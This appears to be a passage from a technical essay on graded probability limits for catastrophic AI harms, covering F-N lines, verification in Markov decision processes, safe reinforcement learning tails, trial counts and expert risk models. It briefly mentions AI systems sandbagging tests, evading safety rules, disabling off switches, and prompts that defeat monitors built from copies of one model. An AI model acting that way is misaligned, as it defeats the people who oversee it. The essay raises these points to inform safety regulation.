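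The argument depends on two assumptions, that many more people will live if humanity survives and that their never existing would be a loss. If eight billion people were alive at any time over the next million years, each living 80 years, 100 trillion people would be born, or 12,500 times the present population. Counting them as deaths on the same line, with C at 10⁻³ and a slope of 1, would reduce the permitted frequency of extinction to 10⁻¹⁷ a year.

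Many people reject the second assumption because they hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that nobody suffers by never being born. On a natural reading, Richens and colleagues' definition of harm has the same consequence, because someone who exists in only one of the two courses of events has no well-being in the other to compare. Other critics doubt that the lives in question would be good ones, or give less weight to the distant future.

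Even if the assumption holds, counting future people only makes extinction a much larger loss of the same kind, further along the same line. A stronger reason to treat it separately is that nobody could correct the mistake, whereas after an ordinary disaster regulators investigate and tighten their limits, and survivors can claim compensation. The same reasoning covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and permanent loss of control to an AI system that leaves people alive. Special treatment should therefore begin at the loss of any chance of recovery, which may happen well before the death toll reaches eight billion.

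Putting a price on extinction doesn't avoid these questions. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. It was about 3.5 times the roughly $8 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency was using when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. A regulator who squares the death toll would weight each death in an extinction eight billion times as heavily as a single death. Posner's total counts only the people alive in 2100, and others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it far too small.

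### Three treatments of the top end

Extending the line to eight billion deaths applies the same rule to every accident, so nobody has to decide where special treatment begins. But the limit for extinction then depends almost entirely on a slope chosen for smaller accidents, and no available world model can support the resulting number. A drafter could instead stop lowering the limit once it reaches the lowest probability that an analyst can credibly defend. With a floor of one in a billion, the Dutch line would become flat at 1,000 deaths. Above that point the rule would have the same defect as a single predicate, and extinction alone could contribute eight expected deaths a year.

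A vertical cut-off instead makes any frequency unacceptable beyond a certain death toll. This can work for a chemical plant, because the amount of toxic material on the site and the number of people within range put a physical ceiling on deaths, and an inspector can check both. A general-purpose AI system has no comparable ceiling. Taken literally, a limit of zero would exclude every system for which the world model includes any route to extinction, however improbable. A system with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of causing extinction would fail in the same way as one with a chance of one in a hundred. The limit would also exclude a system that prevented pandemics and lowered the total risk of extinction, if the system added any such risk of its own. Developers could pass most easily by leaving routes to extinction out of the world model.

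The remaining option is to replace the probability limit with deterministic requirements. These specify failures that the system must withstand, whatever their probability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compare five sectors and find that all of them combine such requirements with probabilistic analysis, in different proportions:

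| Sector | Deterministic element | Probabilistic element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | cooling must prevent core damage after a major pipe break, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time | frequencies of core damage, radioactive release and public harm |
| Aviation | an aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | rating of hazards by likelihood and severity |
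| Cybersecurity | severity scores for known vulnerabilities, largely regardless of how likely an attack is | simulated yearly losses in money |
| Finance | banks must withstand fixed, severe scenarios | Value at Risk and CVaR |
| US Navy submarines | verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | selective use for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

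The submarine programme, SUBSAFE, goes furthest. Its certifiers do not accept probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify them by measurement or test.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs the same mixture. They also claim that some harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that regulators should require deterministic proofs of safety against them. Their comparison supports the first conclusion better than the second. A reactor that survives a pipe break and one further failure may not survive two further failures. An airliner that can climb on one engine can still lose both. SUBSAFE is meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance", and a severity score for a software flaw guarantees nothing. In each case the rule requires a particular defence to hold under stated conditions, which is much easier to check than a claim that the probability of disaster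 is zero.

Touzet and colleagues explain why AI developers cannot yet meet even this kind of requirement. Deterministic analysis starts from a fixed list of credible accidents, and nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose model whose abilities may surprise its makers. Unlike a coolant pipe, a model may also find ways around a safety rule. Some of the worst outcomes, such as loss of control, cannot be tested directly. They add that once models can cause harm severe enough for regulators to want hard guarantees, risk estimates will probably be less useful, because the models will have outgrown the benchmarks or will deliberately underperform in tests. They call for more research on AI whose safety people can verify, including the guaranteed-safe programme.

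In the meantime, regulators could set narrower requirements. They could require that no single human or technical failure lets an AI system disable its own off switch, or that a system that designs DNA sequences cannot order them without a separate authority's approval. Engineers can check such requirements on a defined piece of hardware or software without modelling the whole of society. They can formally specify each requirement as a state the system must never reach, then use a verifier to search for any sequence of steps that leads there.

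Such rules leave a gap, since a system could meet all of them and still cause a catastrophe by a route that nobody listed. American aviation rules address this by applying both a probability limit and rules of this kind to catastrophic failures. An AI specification could combine a probability limit no stricter than the world model can support with a list of defences that must hold even if the estimate is wrong. The limit would then be looser than extending the frequency-consequence line would require, and the regulator would have to say openly that it is not the main protection against extinction.

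## Checking and enforcing graded bounds

If the world model is complete and correct, developers can check a graded bound by calculation. Most AI systems act in settings that nobody has modelled that well, so their developers have to shape the distribution of harm during training and measure it afterwards.

### Searching for a policy that meets every tier

A world model is often a Markov decision process. In each state the system picks an action, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state. The model can also assign each action an amount of harm, such as a number of deaths.

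Randour and colleagues study what they call percentile queries on such models. A percentile query is the question of whether a single policy can keep a quantity within several thresholds, each with its own minimum probability. The tiers of a graded bound fit this form, because a ceiling on the chance of harm is also a floor on the chance of avoiding it:

**P(H ≥ sᵢ) ≤ pᵢ is the same as P(H < sᵢ) ≥ 1 − pᵢ**

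If the probability of ten or more deaths must be at most one in a thousand, the probability of nine or fewer deaths must be at least 99.9%.

Suppose an AI dispatcher has to send two tankers of a toxic chemical, one after the other. A tanker sent by road has a 10% chance of killing one person. A tanker sent by rail has a 4% chance of killing three people. The specification allows at most a 14% chance of one or more deaths and at most a 3.8% chance of three or more. Real limits would be far lower, but large numbers are easier to follow.

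| Plan | One or more deaths (limit 14%) | Three or more deaths (limit 3.8%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both by road | 19% | 0% | fails |
| Both by rail | 7.84% | 7.84% | fails |
| One by road, one by rail | 13.6% | 4% | fails |
| First by road, second by rail if nobody has died, otherwise by road | 13.6% | 3.6% | passes |

The last plan passes because it adjusts to what has already happened. Once the first tanker has killed someone, the dispatcher can no longer avoid the one-death tier and only has to keep the total below three deaths. A second trip by road can't raise it above two.

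To find such a plan, Randour and colleagues' algorithm first adds the running death toll to the state. It treats all tolls of three or more as the same, because neither limit can then be met, and it merges histories that lead to the same point with the same toll. This reduces the dispatcher's 21 possible histories, counting the start, to eight states.

The algorithm then marks the end states that satisfy each limit, "no deaths" for one and "at most two deaths" for the other. The remaining problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Its unknowns are the probabilities that the policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

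Let a be the probability that the first tanker goes by road. Let u and v be the probabilities that nobody has died after the first trip and that the second tanker goes by road or by rail, respectively. Let w and z be the same for the case in which one person has died. The probability that enters each state must equal the probability that leaves it:

**u + v = 0.9a + 0.96(1 − a)**
**w + z = 0.1a**

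The two limits become

**0.9u + 0.96v ≥ 0.86** (no deaths)
**u + 0.96v + w + 0.96z ≥ 0.962** (at most two deaths)

The plan in the last row of the table corresponds to a = 1, v = 0.9 and w = 0.1, with the other unknowns at zero. The left-hand sides are then 0.864 and 0.964, so both limits hold.

Some limits can be met only by a policy that randomises. Suppose the limits are 11% for one or more deaths and 6% for three or more. Every deterministic plan fails. The plan that passed before has a 13.6% chance of a death, and sending both tankers by rail has a 7.84% chance of three. But if the dispatcher tosses a fair coin to choose between those two plans, the chances average 10.7% and 5.7%, which are within both limits. Randour and colleagues prove that randomising is sometimes necessary, using an example with two separate measures. As the tanker example shows, it can also be necessary with a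 single scale of deaths.

Whether the dispatcher complies then depends on when someone checks. Before the coin toss it meets both limits, but afterwards it follows a plan that breaks one of them. A regulator who objects to this would have to require a deterministic policy, and would then reject some systems that meet every limit in advance.

### One check per tier

If a developer already has a policy rather than needing to search for one, a verifier built for a single harm event can check it one threshold at a time. The verifier calculates the chance of one or more deaths, then the chance of three or more, and compares each with its limit. The system complies if it passes every check.

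The same approach works if the world model leaves people's behaviour unspecified. The verifier finds the worst behaviour for each tier separately, and the system complies if no tier's worst case exceeds that tier's limit.

Running a separate search for each limit doesn't work, because the searches can find different policies. If the dispatcher's limits were 8% for one or more deaths and 3% for three or more, sending both tankers by rail would meet the 8% limit and sending both by road would meet the 3% limit. Each search would succeed, even though no policy meets both limits.

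Running a statistical verifier separately for each tier can also reduce confidence. If each run has a 1% chance of approving a tier that fails, three runs have up to a 3% chance of at least one such mistake. The 2024 guardrail by Bengio and colleagues avoids this because it uses the same set of theories for every tier.

### Which searches are feasible

The computing time for a search depends more on how H adds up harm than on the number of tiers. The table summarises Randour and colleagues' results for the kinds of harm measure a specification might use. Polynomial time grows moderately with problem size and is usually practical, while exponential time quickly becomes impractical.

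| What the limits apply to | Difficulty of finding a policy |
|---|---|
| Worst single event | polynomial |
| Long-run average harm | polynomial |
| Total harm of one kind over a period | polynomial in the size of the model, but time also grows with the largest cut-off |
| Total harm of several kinds, each with its own limits | exponential in the number of kinds |
| Total harm, with later harm discounted | approximate answers only |
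| Harms minus benefits, on four separate measures | no algorithm can solve every case |

For limits on the worst single event, the policy only has to track the tier of the worst event so far. With three tiers, the algorithm needs four copies of the model.

Total harm takes more computation to check because the algorithm has to track the exact death toll. If the highest cut-off is a million deaths, it may need a million and one copies of each state. Rounding every accident up to the next thousand deaths would reduce the number of copies about a thousandfold, but each single-death accident would then count as a thousand deaths.

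A fast general method for checking limits on total harm probably does not exist, because the problem is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The problem is PSPACE-hard even with a single limit, so replacing one limit on total deaths with ten makes the search longer but does not move it into a harder class.

Searching for a policy takes much more computation when deaths, money and privacy have separate limits, because the algorithm has to track every combination of totals. Ten kinds of harm with 100 levels each have 10²⁰ combinations. A verifier with a fixed policy doesn't have to consider these combinations, because it can check each kind of harm separately.

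Counting benefits makes the search harder still, because the running total can then fall as well as rise. The algorithm can't stop once a limit has been passed, since later benefits might bring the total back down. Randour and colleagues show that with four such measures a policy could imitate any computer program. Deciding whether a suitable policy exists would therefore mean deciding whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in every case. This is another reason not to subtract lives saved from lives lost.

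If the specification discounts later harm, the algorithm can return "yes", "no" or "unknown". More computing time narrows the range of thresholds for which the result is "unknown", but eliminating that range would require solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

### Policies learned by trial and error

Nobody has a complete Markov decision process for the world in which a general-purpose AI system acts, so systems often learn by trial and error, and developers build the safety limit into training. In safe reinforcement learning, actions earn rewards and can incur costs, and the usual constraint keeps the average cost of an episode within a set limit.

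This constraint can leave the worst episodes uncontrolled. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used five standard training methods on three tasks in which a simulated robot navigates among hazards. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 time steps, every step in violation adds to its cost, and the budget is 25. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst to estimate CVaR at the 10% level.

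That average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The 18.2 figure comes from a single training run, and the highest result averaged over at least two runs is 14.1 times the budget.

The next table shows some of these results with results from a second set of tests, which added more navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Rewards can be compared only within a task.

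| Task | Training method | Reward | Mean cost (budget 25) | Mean cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| Navigation, PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Navigation, PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| Locomotion, Ant | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Locomotion, HalfCheetah | SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
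| Locomotion, HalfCheetah | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

Only some of these policies were safe on average. In the first set of tests, CPO was the only method that kept its mean cost within the budget, and it earned little reward. The other methods failed to enforce even this limit on the mean, which they were supposed to do. PointPush1 is a clearer case of a mean hiding high-cost episodes. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost there was about a third of the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged three times the budget.

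Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the constraint, over 38 training runs on two of the navigation tasks:

- They made the policy put safety first wherever a learned predictor expected a violation.
- They gave the policy a running figure for how much of its budget was left, and penalised it for overspending.
- They set the penalty for costs according to the upper tail of recent episode costs.
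- They trained the policy on an estimate of the whole distribution of future costs for each action.

None of these worked, because the policies lost their usefulness without becoming safe. On PointGoal1, rewards fell towards zero as the penalties grew, while the mean cost of the worst 10% stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where they tried the last two methods, that cost stayed between 200 and 420. Each configuration had only one training run, so any single result could be due to chance, but the pattern was the same throughout.

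On the locomotion tasks, by contrast, OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, kept the worst 10% within the budget in every run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the other. SAC-Lagrangian also did this on two tasks, and ordinary methods with a stricter internal budget succeeded in comparisons with one run each.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A robot that runs just below the speed limit earns a high reward and incurs no cost, and every HalfCheetah episode under OQ-SAC was safe. On the PointGoal2 navigation task, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1 some safe episodes earned a high reward, but they made up only 7% of the total. Tetteh and Fleming present this only as an association, because all the successes were on locomotion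 tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks. They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one run for each setting. The mean cost of the worst 10% was 41 with one hazard and 397 with sixteen, so even the easiest version exceeded the budget.

If the explanation is right, a stricter limit in training can help a developer find a safe and useful policy only if the system is capable of one. A regulator who sets a graded bound for a task like PointButton1 may in practice forbid the task.

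Meeting Tetteh and Fleming's criterion would still fall far short of meeting a graded bound. A policy passes if its worst ten episodes in 100 have an average cost of at most 25, so one episode in 100 could have a cost of 250, ten times the budget, if the other 99 had zero cost.

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, come closer to a comparison of whole distributions. A designer first specifies a safe reference distribution of costs. During training, the method measures how far the policy's costs have drifted from it, then uses this inequality:

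**risk under the policy ≤ risk under the reference + constant × drift**

Risk here is the average of a function that gives high costs extra weight. While the right-hand side stays within the limit, training optimizes for reward. When it exceeds the limit, training optimizes only for lower costs. Chemingui and colleagues report fewer and less severe violations during training than with earlier methods.

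SteinGate can't check a graded bound as it stands, because it replaces any cost above the budget with the budget. It treats a cost of twice the budget the same as one of fifty times the budget, so the top of the scale works like a binary harm predicate. A designer could instead set the ceiling at the highest severity cut-off and calculate the risk separately for each tier. But the method estimates drift from a sample of episodes, and the drift term would have to be smaller than the tier's limit, which would take an enormous sample for a limit of one in a million.

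### Training language models under a dominance constraint

Chittepu and colleagues tested their dominance constraint on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The constraint compares whole distributions of harm scores instead of averages. As in Safe RLHF, a reward model scored responses for helpfulness and a cost model scored them for harmfulness.

The constraint required a total improvement of 10 points across the quantiles of the reference model's costs. A quantile is the cost that a given share of responses stays below. Sorting costs into quantiles makes it hard to calculate how a small change to the model would affect the total, so a smoothed version of the comparison was used.

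They also gave the quantiles different weights. With equal weights, an improvement counts the same at any level of cost. With all the weight on the costliest responses, the constraint controls CVaR. Weights that rise steadily with cost give measures in between. Corollary 3 of their paper states what any such constraint achieves:

**reduction in weighted risk ≥ required improvement − total of the gaps where the trained model does worse**

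The chosen weights apply to every gap in this formula. In the earlier example, a trained model improves on 99% of responses but does far worse on the rest. If all the weight is on the worst 1%, the model shows no improvement and fails.

The table compares the variants with Safe RLHF. The cost model from training rated responses to held-out prompts as safe or unsafe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts from outside the training data, a separate language model judged which of two responses was less harmful. The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties.

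| Training method | Responses rated safe | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| Dominance, weight near one quantile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| Dominance, weight on the costliest responses (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Dominance, weights that rise with cost (four versions) | 94–96% | 25–34% | 20–29% |

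The variant with equal weights is the plain dominance constraint, and it did no better than a limit on the average. Most of the gains came from variants that put extra weight on responses scored as more harmful. These gains were modest, at one to four percentage points over Safe RLHF, and the results for several variants differed a lot between the three training runs. The CVaR variant and two others were also less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model.

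The CVaR variant shows that a model can have a better tail than another without dominating it. Its worst responses had lower costs than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher. A distribution that dominates another can't have a higher average cost, so neither model dominates the other.

A developer could replace the reference model's quantiles with quantiles from a regulator's limit curve, so that training pushes the model towards the graded bound. But the training compares samples of responses, and a sample of a thousand contains almost no information about a one-in-a-million response. The method can shape the common part of the distribution and perhaps the worst 1%, but the rarer tiers require other methods.

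### How many trials a rare tier needs

Suppose a system has gone through n independent trials without a failure. Its failure probability p could still be above zero, since a system with a small p will often pass. The usual upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that would give only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To show that p is at most one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. For the three-tier specification from the previous sections, in which each trial is one system running for one year, the numbers are:

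| Cut-off | Highest permitted probability | Trials needed | Time needed with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | about 4 months |
| 1,000 deaths | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 300 years |
| 1 million deaths | 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 3 million years |

Trials can check only the lowest tier's bound, and even those trials may not be independent, because copies of the system share the same flaws and often face the same events. A new version of the system would also need a new record unless the developer could show that the old one still applied.

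A clean test record gives the same upper bound on probability at every severity. After 3,000 trials with no deaths, that bound is one in a thousand both for ten or more deaths and for a million or more. The limit line falls as harm grows, so at the million-death tier the bound is ten million times higher than the limit.

A system that complies can also easily fail the test. If its failure probability is exactly at the limit of one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure probability almost 60 times lower than the limit. A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

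Engineers avoid the need for so many trials by dividing an accident into steps. Suppose a toxic gas release requires three safety barriers to fail, each with a probability of one in a hundred. Supporting each figure takes about 300 trials without a failure. If the barriers fail independently, the combined probability is one in a million, and supporting it takes about 900 trials instead of three million. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces this approach to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large study to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster from the failure probabilities of the reactor's parts.

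This calculation relies heavily on the assumption that the barriers fail independently. If 1% of the first barrier's failures have a cause that also defeats the other two, the probability of a release is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. In an AI system, for example, if the three barriers are copies of the same model checking each other's work, a prompt that gets past one will probably get past all of them.

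Developers can also run millions of trials in simulation. Because a simulator is a model of the world, these trials measure how often failures occur in the model but not how often the model is wrong.

### Model error as a floor under every tier

Let ε be the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Let m(s) be the chance of harm s or worse when the model is right, which is the figure that the verifier calculates, and let q(s) be the chance when it is wrong. The overall probability is

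**P(H ≥ s) = (1 − ε) × m(s) + ε × q(s)**

Even if the verifier proves that m(s) is zero, the overall probability is still ε × q(s). If q(s) is unknown, a cautious analyst has to allow for it being 1, so the guarantee can't be better than ε at any severity.

Suppose ε is one in 10,000, which would be impressive for a model of human society. Under the three-tier specification, the bound at 10 deaths is still achievable, because ε is only a tenth of the limit. At 1,000 deaths ε is 100 times the limit, and at a million deaths it is a million times the limit. More computing time and better proofs would not change this, because they reduce m(s) but not ε.

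The floor rises with the length of the period because Dalrymple and colleagues' formula assumes a chance of error at each step. For a model that advances one hour at a time, keeping the floor below one in a million for a year requires an error probability of about one in nine billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, checking the model's predictions to that standard would take more than 26 billion hours without a mistake.

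A verifier can lower the floor by requiring the bound to hold in several world models. Then ε is the probability that all of them are wrong, which will not be much smaller than for a single model if their designers overlooked the same things.

Limiting q(s), the chance of harm when the model is wrong, may be more promising. Suppose an AI system controls one chemical plant and has no network connection, and at most 500 people live within range of the plant's gas. Even if the model of its behaviour is badly wrong, the system can hardly kill a million people, so q(s) is close to zero at that tier. This argument depends on a few physical facts that an inspector can check. Nobody can make a similar argument for a general-purpose system with millions of users and internet access, and the floor probably applies at every level of severity.

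### Risk models and expert estimates

When analysts can neither test a tier nor prove a bound for it, they rely on judgement. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, compare two ways of turning that judgement into numbers.

One is a scenario-based method that Murray and others proposed in 2025. Analysts describe a route to harm, such as a cyberattack, and divide its risk into the frequency of attempts, the probability that each step succeeds and the size of the damage. They use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change each figure. The analysts fit a probability distribution to the experts' answers and run the scenario many times with values drawn from it, which gives a range for the expected damage per year.

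A companion study on cyberattacks uses two benchmarks of hacking skill and considers four effects of AI: more attackers, more attacks per attacker, higher success rates at each step and greater damage. For some of its estimates, it uses language models that imitate human experts, which makes the method cheaper to repeat. Those estimates may repeat the models' errors and omissions, including any about their own abilities.

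The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each combination. It can represent defences as well as attacks, and its output can be the probability that harm crosses a threshold, the figure needed for a severity tier. But the number of probabilities required grows quickly. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, and experts would have to supply most of them. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to new defences.

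Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs have weaknesses. Benchmarks show whether a capability exists, not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Experts can be biased and struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate against. Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent, which they say is rarely justified. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be correlated.

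That assumption strongly affects the width of the final range. Suppose a route to a 1,000-death accident has four steps, and the top of the experts' 90% range for each step is ten times the bottom. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the top of the range for the whole route will be about 100 times the bottom. If the experts are instead too optimistic about every step, or too pessimistic about every step, the top will be 10,000 times the bottom.

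Suppose the middle estimate for the route is one in a million, exactly the limit for that tier. The 90% range is one in ten million to one in 100,000 if the errors are independent, and one in 100 million to one in 10,000 if they are shared. The specification requires a single probability, and the middle estimate is the wrong one to use. With shared errors, there is a 5% chance that the true figure is above one in 10,000. That possibility alone contributes at least five in a million to the probability of the accident, five times the limit.

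The right figure is the average over the whole range. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 2.7 in a million with independent errors and about 50 in a million with shared ones. A developer who reported the middle estimate would appear to meet the limit in both cases, although the system exceeds it by a factor of nearly three in the first and about 50 in the second. The experts' uncertainty raises the average, so better evidence can bring a system into compliance even if the middle estimate stays the same.

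Analysts can check part of a risk model against past incidents. Jackson and colleagues warn that sources often disagree about how much damage an incident did, and that reports seldom show what role an AI system played. As criminals and states use AI more routinely, it will also become harder to find attacks without AI for comparison. These checks work best for the least severe harms, where there are enough incidents to count. A model that correctly predicts the number of accidents with ten deaths could still be badly wrong about accidents with a million, particularly if the larger accidents happen in a different way.

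## Where limit lines and risk matrices give inconsistent verdicts

A graded limit can give contradictory verdicts even when every estimate is correct. For example, two systems can each exceed a limit line, yet pass when a regulator assesses them together against a line twice as high. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) object that limit lines are inconsistent in this way and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They recommend that regulators compare average harm instead.

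### A verdict that depends on one point

Let F(N) be a system's F-N curve and C(N) the limit line. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument using an "intolerability measure", v:

**v = the largest value of F(N)/C(N) over all N**

The system passes if v is at most 1. If v is 3, the system reaches three times the limit at its worst point. If v is 0.5, the system would still pass if every accident became twice as frequent. A regulator who compares systems by v uses a minimax rule, picking the system with the lowest maximum regardless of the rest of its curve.

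*F-N Criterion lines*, by the engineer Høj, shows how much expected deaths can differ between two curves with the same v. The limit is 0.01/N a year. One system has a single possible accident, exactly on the line, so it causes 0.01 expected deaths a year whatever the size of the accident. The other system's curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths, and it causes 0.075 expected deaths a year. Both have a v of 1, but the second causes 7.5 times as many expected deaths. That factor implies a largest accident of about 1,000 deaths. If the curve continued to eight billion deaths, the factor would be about 23.

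If the first system's accident became 10% more frequent, it would fail with 0.011 expected deaths a year, while the other system would still pass with 0.075.

The gap is wider on a steeper line. At a slope of 2, a system that touches the line everywhere up to its largest accident, of 1,000 deaths, causes more than 1,600 times as many expected deaths as one whose only accident kills 1,000 people at exactly the permitted frequency. A regulator who chose that slope would probably object to counting expected deaths, because the slope is meant to give large accidents extra weight. But even if each accident counts as the square of its death toll, the first system scores about 13 times as high as the second.

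### Two failures that make a pass

Evans and Verlander consider inconsistency the more serious objection. They argue that two systems that are each intolerable should also be intolerable together, and that two systems that are each just tolerable should be just tolerable together.

In the counterexample, one system has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and another has 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100. The limit is 1/N for each system and 2/N for the pair. In the last three rows of the table, both frequencies are 10% higher.

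| | Limit | F at 10 deaths | F at 100 deaths | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1/N | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2 | 1/N | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Both | 2/N | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| System 1, raised | 1/N | 0.11 | 0 | 1.1 |
| System 2, raised | 1/N | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| Both, raised | 2/N | 0.121 | 0.011 | 0.605 |

Each system now fails alone, but the pair passes easily because the two curves are highest relative to the line at different death tolls. At 10 deaths, where System 1 is worst, System 2's frequency is only about a tenth of its own limit. Both frequencies could rise by 81% before the pair failed. The effect grows with the number of systems. If ten systems each had one possible accident, with death tolls of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a billion, each accident could be nine times as frequent as its system's own limit allows and the group would still pass.

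If both curves are below their limits at every N, their sum is below the sum of the limits. The combined curve therefore passes too, so the reverse contradiction cannot occur here.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a thesis on Dutch safety policy, cites Evans and Verlander's example of two airlines that redistribute their activities. Suppose one airline has only small aircraft and the other only large ones, with the raised frequencies from the table, so that both fail. If they exchange half their fleets, each has a frequency of 0.0605 a year at 10 deaths and 0.0055 at 100, and both pass, even though the same aircraft make the same flights and have the same accidents.

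### Minimising expected disutility

Evans and Verlander propose minimising expected disutility instead. An analyst multiplies the disutility u(N) of N deaths by the yearly frequency of accidents with exactly N deaths, then adds up the results for all values of N. A regulator can then prefer the system with the lowest total, or set a ceiling on the total.

This removes the contradiction because the pair's total and ceiling are the sums of the two systems' totals and ceilings. If u(N) is N, each system in the original counterexample has a total of 1 and the pair has a total of 2. With ceilings of 1 for each system and 2 for the pair, all three are just tolerable. After the 10% increase, the totals are 1.1, 1.1 and 2.2, and all three fail. Any other choice of u would also give consistent verdicts.

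Jongejan shows why it is difficult to build the same judgement into a limit line. Suppose a plant has a yearly probability p₁ of an accident with n₁ deaths and a smaller probability p₂ of a worse one with n₂ deaths. A regulator finds this just acceptable and draws a limit line that the plant exactly meets. The line allows a probability of p₁ + p₂ at n₁ deaths. Now suppose the operator eliminates the worse accident. The line then allows the smaller accident a probability of p₁ + p₂, and if this is to be exactly as bad as before,

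**p₁u(n₁) + p₂u(n₂) = (p₁ + p₂)u(n₁)**

which is true only if u(n₂) = u(n₁). The line therefore matches the regulator's judgement only if the larger accident is no worse than the smaller one.

One of Jongejan's examples has a 1% chance of 10 deaths and a 0.01% chance of 100. If the larger accident is eliminated, the limit line allows the probability of the smaller one to rise to 1.01%. A regulator who counts every death equally would accept 1.1%, and one who squares the death toll would accept 2%.

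Somebody still has to choose u, and many analysts use u(N) = N^α, with a higher α for more aversion to large accidents. Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, shows that these functions represent aversion to disasters but neutrality towards risk, and take no account of uncertainty about frequencies. An accident with a known frequency of one in a million a year scores the same as one whose frequency is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. Bedford proposes a family of functions with separate parameters for aversion to disasters and aversion to risk, which does account for this uncertainty.

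Writing the function down at least lets us check what it implies. Høj values each death at 7 million Swiss francs and calculates the indirect damage implied by each exponent. With an exponent α of 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people would have to do nearly 7 trillion francs of damage beyond the deaths themselves. With α at 3, the figure is about 7,000 trillion, while the world's yearly output is below 100 trillion. Høj recommends modelling the indirect damage itself instead.

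### The case for keeping the line

Jongejan accepts that limit lines do not fit expected utility theory but thinks they can still be practical tools for roughly balancing safety against cost. A regulator can use a line to screen for systems that need closer study, without ranking systems by v. The Dutch line already serves as a reference of this kind.

This reply answers the complaint about unreasonable rankings but does little about inconsistency. A screening test should not give different results when two airlines exchange aircraft. A regulator can reduce the problem by testing small units, with limits that add up to the total risk it would accept. Then, if every unit passes, any group of them passes too.

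A limit applied separately to each part of an activity can reject good arrangements. The Dutch limit for transporting dangerous goods applies to each kilometre of a route. Jongejan compares a 25-kilometre route on which every kilometre just meets the limit with one on which a single kilometre has five times the permitted risk and the rest have little. The second route fails although its total risk is lower. If its other 24 kilometres each had a tenth of the permitted risk, its total would be 7.4 times the limit for one kilometre, compared with 25 times for the route that passes. People living beside the dangerous kilometre might still prefer the local limit, but a limit on each resident's own risk would protect them more directly.

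Another advantage of a limit line is that people don't have to agree on the disutility function u, because a system that passes is at least as good as the reference system under any u that never falls as deaths rise. A regulator learns much less when a system fails, because failure proves only that some possible u would rank the system below the reference, and perhaps nobody holds that u.

The bound on average harm also answers part of the first objection. Under the Dutch line, a system that passes causes at most 0.0016 expected deaths a year, so even if two passing systems differ by a factor of 1,600, the gap between them is less than 0.0016 expected deaths a year. Regulators who find that maximum too high can lower C.

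For AI, the strongest reason to keep separate limits may be that expected disutility, like expected deaths, depends heavily on the probabilities that are hardest to estimate. Squaring the death toll increases this dependence. A one-in-ten-billion chance of killing eight billion people would add 6.4 billion to the expected disutility, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten would add 0.1.

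### Risk matrices and reversed rankings

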